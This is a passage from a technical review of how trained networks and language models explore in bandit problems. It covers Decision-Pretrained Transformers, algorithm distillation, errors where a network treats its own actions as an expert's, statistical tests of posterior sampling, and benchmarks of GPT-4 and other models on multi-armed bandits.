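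The guarantee also covers only bandits drawn from the training distribution. Lin and colleagues noticed in early experiments that their networks did poorly when the rewards shifted or the game went on longer than in training. Lee and colleagues had better results with noise levels and kinds of reward absent from training. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) explains that the records also change in use, because a rule fixed in advance chooses the actions in the training records, whereas a deployed network reads records of its own actions.

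### Copying a learner and maximising reward

A network that learns from its own trials can also be trained to imitate another learner, instead of to predict the best action. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves by trial and error, on many separate tasks and saved everything it did from its first attempts onward. They then trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the history so far. Because the algorithm gets better as its history grows, the transformer has to reproduce the improvement to predict well.

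In the ideal case, the network copies the source algorithm, including its faults. If the histories came from a greedy gambler who always pulls K, the network would always pull K. Yet Laskin and colleagues report that their networks learned from fewer trials than the source algorithms did. A likely reason is that training can use histories that leave out most of the episodes, so that each remaining episode improves more on the one before.

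A third method trains the network directly to maximize total reward. The network is never given $\theta$, so its actions can depend only on its record. The Bayes-adaptive policy is by definition the policy with the highest expected total reward under that restriction.

For the gambler with arms K and U, the three kinds of training would ideally lead to these rewards:

| What training asks of the network | Ideal result | Expected reward, three pulls | Expected reward, four pulls |
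|---|---|---|---|
| Name the better arm | Posterior sampling | 1.725 | 2.325 |
| Copy a greedy gambler | Greedy | 1.800 | 2.400 |
| Maximise total reward | Bayes-adaptive policy | 1.800 | 2.433 |

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether training on reward reaches its target. They trained small recurrent networks on two-armed bandits with 20 pulls and compared them with the Gittins index policy, which scores each arm by its record and pulls the one with the highest score. The rewards were almost indistinguishable. They compared rewards and not choices because several policies can be equally good. They also found that a simple learned mapping could translate the networks' memory states into the tallies the Gittins policy uses, and back again. (With two unknown arms and a fixed last pull, the Gittins policy is only near-optimal.)

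This is good evidence that a network can learn to plan its exploration rather than just sample. But the bandits were among the simplest kinds. Training on reward also needs a simulator in which the network can act, while the other two methods can use saved data.

A network trained on reward also learns the training distribution more thoroughly than one trained to copy an algorithm, which can hurt it when the distribution changes. Laskin and colleagues tested networks on ten-armed bandits whose rewards were usually under odd-numbered arms in training and usually under even-numbered arms in the test. The network that had learned to copy UCB coped better with the switch than one trained on reward. A Bayesian would expect this, because a policy that maximises reward on the training bandits should rely on odd arms usually being better, while UCB does not use that fact.

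The best way to explore also depends on the goal. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, study learners that only have to identify the right answer, such as which arm is best, after a set number of trials. If the gambler with K and U had this goal, every pull of K would be wasted, and a posterior sampler would waste more than half its early pulls. Their method trains one transformer with log loss to give the posterior over answers, much as DPT does. It trains another with reinforcement learning to choose the trials, and rewards it according to how probable the leading answer is at the end.

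### How a predictor can mislead itself

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why training a network to continue recordings of experts at work can fail even if the network predicts perfectly.

In one example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The network is trained on recordings of the expert but is not told in advance where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half, which is correct as a forecast of the expert's choice.

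The network then samples an action from its forecast and opens the left box. In every recording in which the expert opened the left box, the prize was there, so the network assigns probability one to finding the prize. The true probability is still one half, but the network conditions on its own random choice as if it had been made by the expert, who knew where the prize was.

The martingale test would not detect this mistake. The probability the network assigns to the prize being on the left starts at one half and jumps to 1 or 0 equally often, so its average stays at one half.

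The error is in the update. For a configuration $\theta$, an action $a$ and an observed result $o$, the two possible updates are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The first formula is right for an action by the expert, whose choice depends on $\theta$. In the second, the notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an *intervention*, an action that comes from outside the process that normally produces it. The second formula omits the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ because the network chose without knowing $\theta$. The network should learn from the result of its action but not from the fact that it took the action. Under this formula, when the network opens the left box, the probability of a prize stays at one half until the network looks inside.

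In longer problems the mistake can compound. Ortega and colleagues also describe a bandit with five arms, in which the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a network imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. This failure divides the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by three. But if the network treats its own pull as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six. Its probability that arm 3 is best then rises from 0.20 to 0.33, when it should fall to 0.08.

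They ran each kind of update three times, with 20 pulls per run. With the mistaken update, two runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of them chose arm 3 on 19 of 20 pulls although it gave a reward only five times. With the correct update, all three runs ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Six runs are only an illustration, but the result is unsurprising given the arithmetic.

More recordings of the expert don't help. If the network opens the left box when the recorded expert opened the right one, that recording doesn't show the result of opening the left box. A recording in which the expert opens the left box first comes from a case where the prize was on the left, so using it would bring back the same error.

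Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the network act during training, record its actions, and train it to predict what the expert would have done instead. In the box example, the network opens the left box, finds a frog, and is then shown that the expert would have chosen the right one. DPT's training has the same structure, except that another uninformed rule chooses the recorded actions. Algorithm distillation avoids the problem for a similar reason, because the source algorithm also chose its actions without information about the task. Laskin and colleagues found that a network trained only on expert histories did badly on their bandits. This would be expected if the network treated its own pulls as an expert's, though they attribute the failure to the lack of any learning in those histories.

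The same update is not a mistake in the modified version of DPT for tasks with several steps. The network sticks to one plan because it treats its earlier actions in an episode as an expert's. This does no harm because those actions count as the network's own in the record it carries over to the next episode.

Language models learn mostly from text by people who knew things the text doesn't state. If a model continuing a doctor's notes writes a diagnosis based on little evidence, the rest of its continuation will tend to treat that diagnosis as the conclusion of a doctor who examined the patient. Ortega and colleagues expect this error to be small when the prompt makes the hidden facts clear, and large when the prompt is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information. Training on reward should reduce the error, since the network then learns from records that contain its own uninformed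 actions.

### Testing trained networks

An ideal DPT is a posterior sampler, but a trained DPT's low regret doesn't show that it is one, because many different policies have similar regret. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore tested two properties that a posterior sampler must have under any prior.

First, records with the same sufficient statistic must lead to the same action probabilities. In a bandit with separate arms, the statistic is the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. Chen and colleagues changed records in two ways that preserve this statistic. They either sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest or replaced each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise that sums to zero.

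The second test is whether the network's actions satisfy the martingale property. When the network extends a record with pulls and rewards it generates itself, its probability of choosing each arm should stay the same on average. DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. *DPT′* predicts the best arm and that arm's reward. *GDPT* learns from records of Thompson sampling and predicts the next pull and its reward.

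They used bandits with normally distributed rewards, bandits that pay 0 or 1 (Bernoulli bandits), and linear bandits, with 5,000 samples per test. The table shows how many tests each network failed at the 5% level:

| Network | Same statistic, same action probabilities | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | not testable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

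The networks failed even where they acted well. With normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether sensitivity to order explained the failures. They rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the record could not affect the output, and retrained them on the bandits with normally distributed rewards. Sorting the record now made no difference, but the networks still failed all 24 tests with replaced rewards, and DPT′ failed all 30 martingale tests.

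### How large the violations are

With 5,000 samples, a test can detect very small deviations. Chen and colleagues' tables list p-values, some of them below $10^{-300}$, which show that a deviation is real but not that it is large. Their test statistic is

$$T^2 = N\,\bar Z^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}\bar Z$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $\bar Z$ the average change in the action probabilities and $S$ the covariance of those changes. The quantity $\sqrt{T^2/N}$ is therefore the average change measured in standard deviations, for whichever combination of arms makes it stand out most. Working back from the p-values gives these sizes for DPT's 56 tests:

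| Bandit | Smallest change the test can call significant | DPT's average change |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed rewards | 0.04 | 0.32 to more than 0.53 |
| Bernoulli | 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| Linear | 0.06 | 0.08 to 0.30 |

Most of these changes are well above the threshold, so the large sample is not the only reason for the failures. But the changes are measured in units of their own standard deviation, which could be tiny. If sorting lowered the probability of an arm by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, the standardised change would be 0.5 and the p-value would be below $10^{-260}$, even though the difference would be too small for a gambler to notice.

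The test is also narrower than a test of sensitivity to equivalent records, because it checks only whether the *average* change in each arm's probability is zero over thousands of randomly drawn bandits. In two of the three kinds of bandit the arms are interchangeable, so a network that treated all five alike would give each an average probability of 0.2 before and after sorting. It would pass even if sorting changed the arm it was most likely to choose every time. In those bandits, the test detected that the networks favour particular arms, and that sorting or replacing the rewards changes which arms they favour and by how much. This violates the invariance, since a posterior sampler's probabilities would not change for any record, but it tells us little about how much a typical record's order matters.

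The altered records are also atypical. The chance that 50 different rewards arrive in ascending order is about one in $10^{64}$. The replacement noise was uniform between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation was nearly twice that of the real noise. A real posterior sampler would handle such records correctly, but training does almost nothing to make a network do so, just as it did little to make the GINC networks handle prompts.

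The networks were also small, with four layers and 32 numbers per token. For two of the three kinds of bandit, they trained on 80,000 examples, far fewer than the millions of sequences Feder and Urbanke used for their source with secret assignments. So the results rule out exact posterior sampling in these networks but don't show how close a larger one could get to it.

A more informative test would shuffle ordinary records at random and measure how much the action probabilities change for each record, ignoring the direction of the change. This would show how much a violation could affect reward, since the expected reward of the next pull can change by at most the total change in action probabilities times the gap between the best and worst arms.

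### Whether an ideal network would pass

Another problem with the martingale test is that even a perfect DPT′ would fail it. DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best arm, so when it simulates a pull of any arm, it draws a reward as if that arm were the best one. The simulated rewards therefore tend to be too high.

The gambler with arms K and U shows the effect. An ideal DPT′ begins by giving U a probability of 0.4. If it invents a pull of K, nothing changes. If it invents a pull of U, the correct probability of a payout is 0.5, and U's average probability afterwards would be $0.5\times0.64+0.5\times0.16=0.40$, as the martingale property requires. But DPT′ has learned what U pays when U is the better arm, which is 0.8 on average. Its calculation is

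$$0.8\times0.64 + 0.2\times0.16 = 0.544$$

Averaged over both possible pulls, U's probability rises from 0.40 to $0.6\times0.40+0.4\times0.544$, or about 0.458. Each further invented pull of U raises it again.

Given any real record, this network chooses each action with exactly the probability that a posterior sampler would. It fails because it generates rewards from one distribution and then updates as if they came from another. Chen and colleagues' proof of the martingale property assumes that the generated data and the posterior come from the same joint model, which is not true of DPT′. Its 80 failures, and the 30 after the order-invariant redesign, are therefore not evidence against posterior sampling.

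GDPT is a fairer test, because it learns to predict the rewards of the arms a Thompson sampler pulls. An ideal GDPT would pass if the Thompson sampler that produced its records had the right prior. For Bernoulli bandits, it apparently did. For normally distributed rewards, the arms' mean rewards came from a uniform distribution, but the Thompson sampler seems to have used a bell-shaped prior, as Lee and colleagues' did. An ideal GDPT would then copy actions based on one prior and predict rewards based on another, so it could fail too.

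GDPT came closest to passing on the Bernoulli bandits. When it started from 50 pulls it had chosen itself, the average changes were 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations. Both of the tests it passed were on these bandits. Five more of the 15 tests with self-chosen records would count as passes after a standard correction for running 15 tests. But from self-chosen records of 300 pulls or more, the change was about 0.32 standard deviations in one test and more than 0.5 in the other two. Part of that increase may come from measuring in standard deviations, because action probabilities vary less once the evidence is strong, which makes a small steady drift look larger.

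Each of these results also comes from a single starting record. Chen and colleagues describe the variants' reward predictions as Gaussian. If that includes the Bernoulli bandits, GDPT extended its records with rewards other than 0 and 1, which it had never seen in training, and this could explain some of the drift.

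## How well language models explore when they must act to learn

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned to explore from records of bandit problems. Most language models have had no such training, so they must choose arms using what they learned from text and from later training as assistants. A model that chooses badly never gets the evidence it needs, even if it could have used that evidence well.

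### GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

Much of the later work builds on a test from *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). In its main bandit, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, and the model had 100 pulls.

The prompt varied in five ways, giving 32 versions. The arms were either buttons or advertisements, and the prompt either included or omitted a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation. Past results appeared as a raw list or as a summary of each arm's number of pulls and average reward. The model had to choose one arm or give a probability for every arm, and it could either reason in writing first or give only the answer. GPT-3.5 was tested on all 32 prompts, while GPT-4, which cost far more to run, was tested on ten combinations of prompt and sampling setting.

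Only one combination led to reliable exploration: GPT-4 with the buttons, the hint, the summary and step-by-step reasoning, always choosing the most probable next token. The others failed in one of two ways. In a *suffix failure*, the model never pulls the best arm again after some point. In a *uniform-like failure*, it pulls all the arms about equally often and never settles on the best one.

| Player | Games with no pull of the best arm in the second half | Pulls of the least-used arm, as a fraction of an equal share |
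|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, the combination that worked | 0% | 0.33 |

The greedy player starts by pulling each arm once. The best arm fails on its first pull with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four succeeds with probability $1-0.6^4=0.87$. If both happen, the player never pulls the best arm again, because its average of zero stays below the other arm's positive average. This happens in 35% of games, and the remaining failures come from less direct bad luck.

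Average reward over 100 pulls would not have revealed the problem. On a scale from 0 (never pulling the best arm) to 1 (always pulling it), GPT-4's median score was 0.63 with the basic prompt and 0.47 with the combination that worked. With only ten games each, luck affected the scores more than the difference in strategy did. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt for 500 pulls, more than 60% of the 20 games ended in suffix failures, and GPT-4's reward fell well behind that of the standard algorithms.

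They conclude that the summary was essential. The summary is a sufficient statistic for this bandit, so an exact Bayesian would play equally well from the raw list. In a longer test of 40 games with 200 pulls, GPT-4 had suffix failures in about five games with the raw list and about one with the summary. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five, so this result is less certain than the finding that most prompts failed.

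Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration with Foundation Models* that models also explored much better when told to find out which arm had the highest probability of success than when told to pull that arm. When told to find the best arm, GPT-4 kept up with the standard algorithms on two-armed bandits if the arms' payout rates differed by 0.4 or more, but fell behind if they differed by 0.2.

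### Gathering evidence and using it

Some models newer than GPT-4 also explore too little. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) replaced the bandit's arms with two AI agents whose success rates the model did not know, and found that even GPT-5 did not explore enough to identify the better agent reliably.

The figures that *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reports for a small model, Qwen3-4B, cannot be right as described. Answering without written reasoning, the model reportedly chose the better of two arms 89.2% of the time, far more often than Thompson sampling. But its reported reward was 11,150 from 12,500 pulls, which is also 89.2%, and the better arm gave a reward only 65% of the time.

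A model can score low in an ordinary bandit because it collected the wrong evidence or because it misread the evidence it had. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates these two failures. One of four buttons flashes red 90% of the time, and the other three flash red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then names the biased one. Only this final answer is scored.

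A red flash multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by $0.9/0.5=1.8$, and a green flash divides them by five. The best strategy is to press the available button that is most likely to be biased, then name the most likely one at the end. A player who does this is right 67.8% of the time.

Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an exact Bayesian would have named the right button from each player's presses. The *sampling loss* is 67.8% minus this rate, and the *inference loss* is the further drop to the player's actual score. The researchers compared a wide range of language models with 46 people, who each played 100 games. Eight of the models played at both a low and a high reasoning setting.

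| Players | Sampling loss (percentage points) | Inference loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Eight models, low reasoning | about 8.1 | about 13.8 |
| The same models, high reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

More reasoning reduced inference loss by about four fifths but sampling loss by just over a third. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one combination of model and setting. At the low reasoning setting, GPT-5's choice of buttons depended very little on what it had seen. The button it named after 15 rounds had an average posterior probability of 52% at the low setting and 80% at the high setting.

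The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing which button to press and 2,000 to 5,000 when choosing its final answer, so the models did not simply think less about their presses. A more likely explanation is that combining a finished list of results is a familiar calculation, while deciding which result to collect next requires the model to do that calculation and act on it every round.

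Work on decisions also finds that reasoning helps some models far more than others. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured regret, which is how much a model loses by not making the best decision under the correct posterior. In one version of its synthetic task, reasoning cut GPT-5.5's regret from 0.029 to 0.005, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 0.007 to 0.005.

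Language models can explore too much as well as too little. With most prompts, GPT-4 gave up on good arms too early. In the button game, models spread their presses too widely, although the best strategy is to keep pressing the favourite. In both cases, they did not direct their choices to where the evidence was most useful. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

### Labels that help or mislead

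A real agent's options usually have names that suggest which ones are good. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested language models with both accurate and misleading names. The bandit had three arms with rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the model had ten turns. In the main tests the rewards had no noise, so one pull of an arm revealed its exact value, although the prompt told the model to expect some variation.

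The arms had one of four kinds of label:

- random strings such as "f4tjo5"
- ranks, from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward"
- words with a good, neutral or bad tone, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful"
- descriptions that call on knowledge of the world, such as fertile grassland and desert for a farmer choosing a field.

The *helpful* version gave the best arm the best-sounding label, and the *misleading* version swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. The prompt also set the game in one of three scenarios: a plain bandit, a farm or a clothing shop.

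Austin and colleagues score each game by *normalised regret*, the reward lost as a fraction of the most a player could lose. Always pulling the worst arm loses 50 per turn, or 500 in all, and scores 1. UCB1, a standard version of the UCB method, ignores labels and scores 0.15. It tries each arm once, which costs $0+25+50=75$, and then stays with the best. These are the results in the plain bandit scenario:

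| Model | Random labels | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks | Misleading ranks, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

With random labels, Qwen3-32B explored about as well as UCB1. With helpful ranks, it immediately chose the best arm and never tried another. Misleading ranks led it immediately to the worst arm, where it usually stayed. In the clothing scenario, OLMo-3.1-32B chose the worst arm on every turn of all ten games.

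The labels act like a strong prior, which saves trials when it is right but lowers reward when it is wrong. Qwen3-32B, which relies on rank labels, beats UCB1 on average if the labels are right more than about 81% of the time (since $0.19\times0.79=0.15$), and many real labels are at least that reliable.

### Would a Bayesian have recovered?

Suppose a Bayesian player believes that the rank labels are right with probability $p$ and otherwise exactly reversed. It pulls the arm labeled "Highest Reward" and gets 25. This is no reason to doubt the label, because the player doesn't know the scale of the rewards and the other arms might give even less.

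The player can now test the label by pulling "Lowest Reward" once and then staying with whichever arm paid more. This costs one pull of the worst arm whether the labels are right or reversed, for a normalised regret of 0.10. If the player never tests the label, its regret is 0 when the labels are right and 1 when they are reversed, or $1-p$ on average. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if

$$1-p > \frac{1}{10}$$

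A Bayesian player who was 95% sure of the labels would never test them. They would lose everything in the misleading version and never find out, because pulling the same arm again provides no new information. The same reasoning keeps a gambler on the known arm when few pulls remain. So Austin and colleagues go too far when they call any influence of the labels a deviation from "normative reward-driven decision-making". Using the labels is a mistake only if the prior is unreasonable or the player fails to act on it correctly.

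There is some evidence that Qwen3-32B makes such a mistake. In another test, the prompt included a warning that labels might be misleading and were not guaranteed to correlate with reward. A player who believed this should no longer have been 90% sure of the ranks, but Qwen3-32B's regret with misleading ranks fell only from 0.79 to 0.47. When the prompt also included an instruction to explore, its regret was about 0.25. With helpful ranks, the warning and the instruction together raised its regret from zero to 0.17, about as much as trying every arm would add.

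Changing the number of turns would be a better test. In a game of $T$ turns, a Bayesian should test the labels whenever $1-p$ is greater than $1/T$. With 100 turns, even a player who was 98% sure should test them. If a model ignored another arm equally often in games of 10 and 100 turns, its choices would not reflect the value of what it could learn.

Gemini's smaller losses may be partly due to reasoning. Austin and colleagues limited Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B to 150 tokens of reasoning but set no limit for Gemini, so the comparison doesn't separate differences between models from differences in reasoning. Misleading labels also hurt Gemini. In the clothing scenario, its regret was 0.07 when products suited the weather and 0.56 when the researchers reversed the rewards so that, for example, a heavy parka did best in warm weather, a possibility few people would test early either. Every figure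 for a model comes from only ten games, so small differences mean little.

Some of these tests also compared a raw list of past results with a summary, which GPT-4 had needed. With random labels, Qwen3-32B's regret fell from 0.23 with the list to 0.16 with the summary in the bandit scenario, and from 0.38 to 0.15 on the farm.

### Negative rewards

Models explored much more when every reward was lowered by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. This shift doesn't change which arm is best or how much worse the others are. Qwen3-32B's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 with misleading ranks and rose from zero to 0.15 with helpful ranks. With the lowered rewards, it behaved much like UCB1 in both cases.

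A Bayesian agent could react this way if it had prior expectations about the scale of rewards. Most rewards in text are positive, so a payout of −75 from an option called "Highest Reward" is evidence that the label is wrong, while a payout of 25 is not.

Austin and colleagues separated the effect of a payout's sign from that of its size by making the model start with the arm that had the best-sounding label and setting that arm's payout to values between −2 and 2. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B were much more likely to switch arms when the payout was below zero, but its size had no consistent effect. A prior with zero as a natural floor would produce a jump in switching at zero. But under most such priors, a larger loss should also be stronger evidence against the label, and the models showed no clear sign of this.

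### Learning more from wins than from losses

A player's own results can also mislead it if it gives wins more weight than losses. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 1.3, a model from 2023, in four imaginary casinos. Each casino had two slot machines, which paid either 25% or 75% of the time. The researchers fitted a form of exponential smoothing to the model's choices, in which each result moves a machine's estimated value a fraction of the way towards that result. This fraction, the *learning rate*, could differ between results that were better and worse than expected. The best-fitting rates were 0.87 for better results and 0.10 for worse ones.

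We can work out what such a player would come to believe. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average estimate for a machine that pays with probability $p$ settles at

$$\frac{0.87\,p}{0.87\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}$$

The player's learned value is 0.74 for a machine that pays 25% of the time and 0.96 for one that pays 75% of the time. A player that started on the poor machine would soon value it at about 0.74, well above the 0.5 it assumes for an untried machine. It would then have little reason to try the better one, which is how a suffix failure begins. A Bayesian with a beta prior would give wins and losses equal weight.

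However, Schubert and colleagues inferred these learning rates from choices rather than stated forecasts. A player that tends to repeat its last choice will seem to ignore losses, even if its beliefs are accurate. Their other results fit a preference for the chosen option. When the prompt also showed what the unchosen machine would have paid, Claude learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. They also trained small networks from scratch to maximise reward on similar tasks and found the same pattern. Since networks trained this way can come close to the Bayes-adaptive policy, asymmetric learning rates fitted to choices are weak evidence of non-Bayesian beliefs.

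The effect of wording is harder to justify. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt implied that the model had no control over which machine it played, but a machine's payouts are equally informative whoever pulls the lever, provided that person has no extra knowledge about the machines.

### Writing out posterior sampling

One remedy is to stop relying on the model to explore by itself and have it carry out the steps of a known algorithm. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this with posterior sampling for tasks that consist of many separate episodes. They divide the work among three calls to a language model:

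1. The first call reads a written description of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and makes up one complete hypothesis that fits.
2. The second acts through a whole episode as if the hypothesis were true.
3. The third revises the description in light of what happened.

In the word game Wordle, for instance, the player must find a hidden five-letter word from clues about its letters. The description covers what the clues have revealed so far, and the hypothesis is a possible hidden word. An ordinary posterior sampling program needs a formula for the posterior and a way to find the best plan. Here a language model handles both the posterior and the planning in words, so the method can handle tasks that nobody has written a formula for.

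The results depended heavily on the model. In an environment where actions had partly random effects, the agent using GPT-4o had total regret that grew linearly, so it kept losing about as much in each episode and never learned to act well. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the same procedure had about as little regret as the classic algorithm. As these environments grew larger, the method eventually did worse because the models planned poorly.

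The procedure also has the weaknesses of its parts. The written description is not a probability distribution, and the model is not guaranteed to generate each hypothesis with the probability a true posterior would assign it.

Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, leave the Bayesian calculation to ordinary software and use the language model only to propose candidates. Their method searches for the best item in a huge set, such as all proteins up to a certain length. After each round of tests, a Gaussian process gives every candidate $x$ an expected reward $\mu_x$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_x$. They then fine-tune the language model to raise the average, over its own proposals, of

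$$\mu_x + \sqrt{-2\ln \pi_x}\;\sigma_x$$

where $\pi_x$ is the probability that the model proposes $x$. The second term rewards exploration. A candidate that the model proposes half the time gets a bonus of 1.2 times its uncertainty, while one that it proposes 1% of the time gets 3.0 times. Under this objective, the model's proposals approximate posterior sampling.

Menet and colleagues prove a regret bound with two parts. One is similar to the usual bound for Thompson sampling, and the other grows with the distance between the model's proposals and the ideal ones. Starting from a pretrained model helps keep that distance small, provided the model's prior already favours good candidates. On three tasks (improving answers to common questions, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits), the method needed fewer tests than the alternatives they tried, including prompting a model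 with past results.

### Fine-tuning on bandits

The most direct remedy is to train a language model to play bandits well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Greedy Wins* with Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some learned from worked examples of the UCB calculation. Others learned by reinforcement in games of 50 pulls, using either the rewards from the arms or a reward for choosing the same arm as UCB.

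They then tested the models on games of 300 pulls. The table shows results for the larger model on five arms with noisy rewards, averaged over 64 games:

| Player | Reward per pull | Pulls of the best arm | Games with no pull of the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on worked examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Trained on rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
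| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Every kind of training raised the larger model's reward to about the level of the standard algorithms. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on a score based on each arm's true average reward, and needed UCB as a teacher to improve.

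Training also introduced suffix failures, which the untrained model did not have. The model trained to match UCB abandoned the best arm in six of 64 games, compared with three for UCB itself. That difference could easily be chance, but the model's written reasoning shows why it might be real. UCB gives arm $a$ the score

$$Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}}$$

where $Q_a$ is the arm's average reward, $N_a$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, $t$ is the total number of pulls and $C$ is a constant. In 98% of its answers, the trained model instead used a formula with $\log(N_a+1)$ in place of $\log t$.

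This small change removes the reason to return to a neglected arm. For an arm with two pulls and $C=0.5$, the value Chen and colleagues used, the UCB bonus grows from 0.54 after ten total pulls to 0.84 after 300, so the player eventually tries the arm again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the player pulls the arm again, so an arm's score may never recover from a poor start.

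Chen and colleagues suggest that the greedy formula arose because UCB comes to pick the arm with the highest average as a game goes on. A model can then match most of UCB's choices by picking that arm, and the few exploratory choices have little influence on training.

Greedy play is sometimes reasonable. A Bayes-adaptive player would also give up on the best arm now and then after an unlucky start, because testing it again sacrifices reward and the number of pulls is limited. With only 50 pulls per game in training, a fairly greedy policy may be close to the best one, and the trained models still earned as much as UCB over 300 pulls. The purely greedy player earned slightly more than Thompson sampling over the same 300 pulls, even though it failed in a quarter of its games. Greed does more harm in much longer games, because a player that has abandoned the best arm keeps losing reward on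 every pull.
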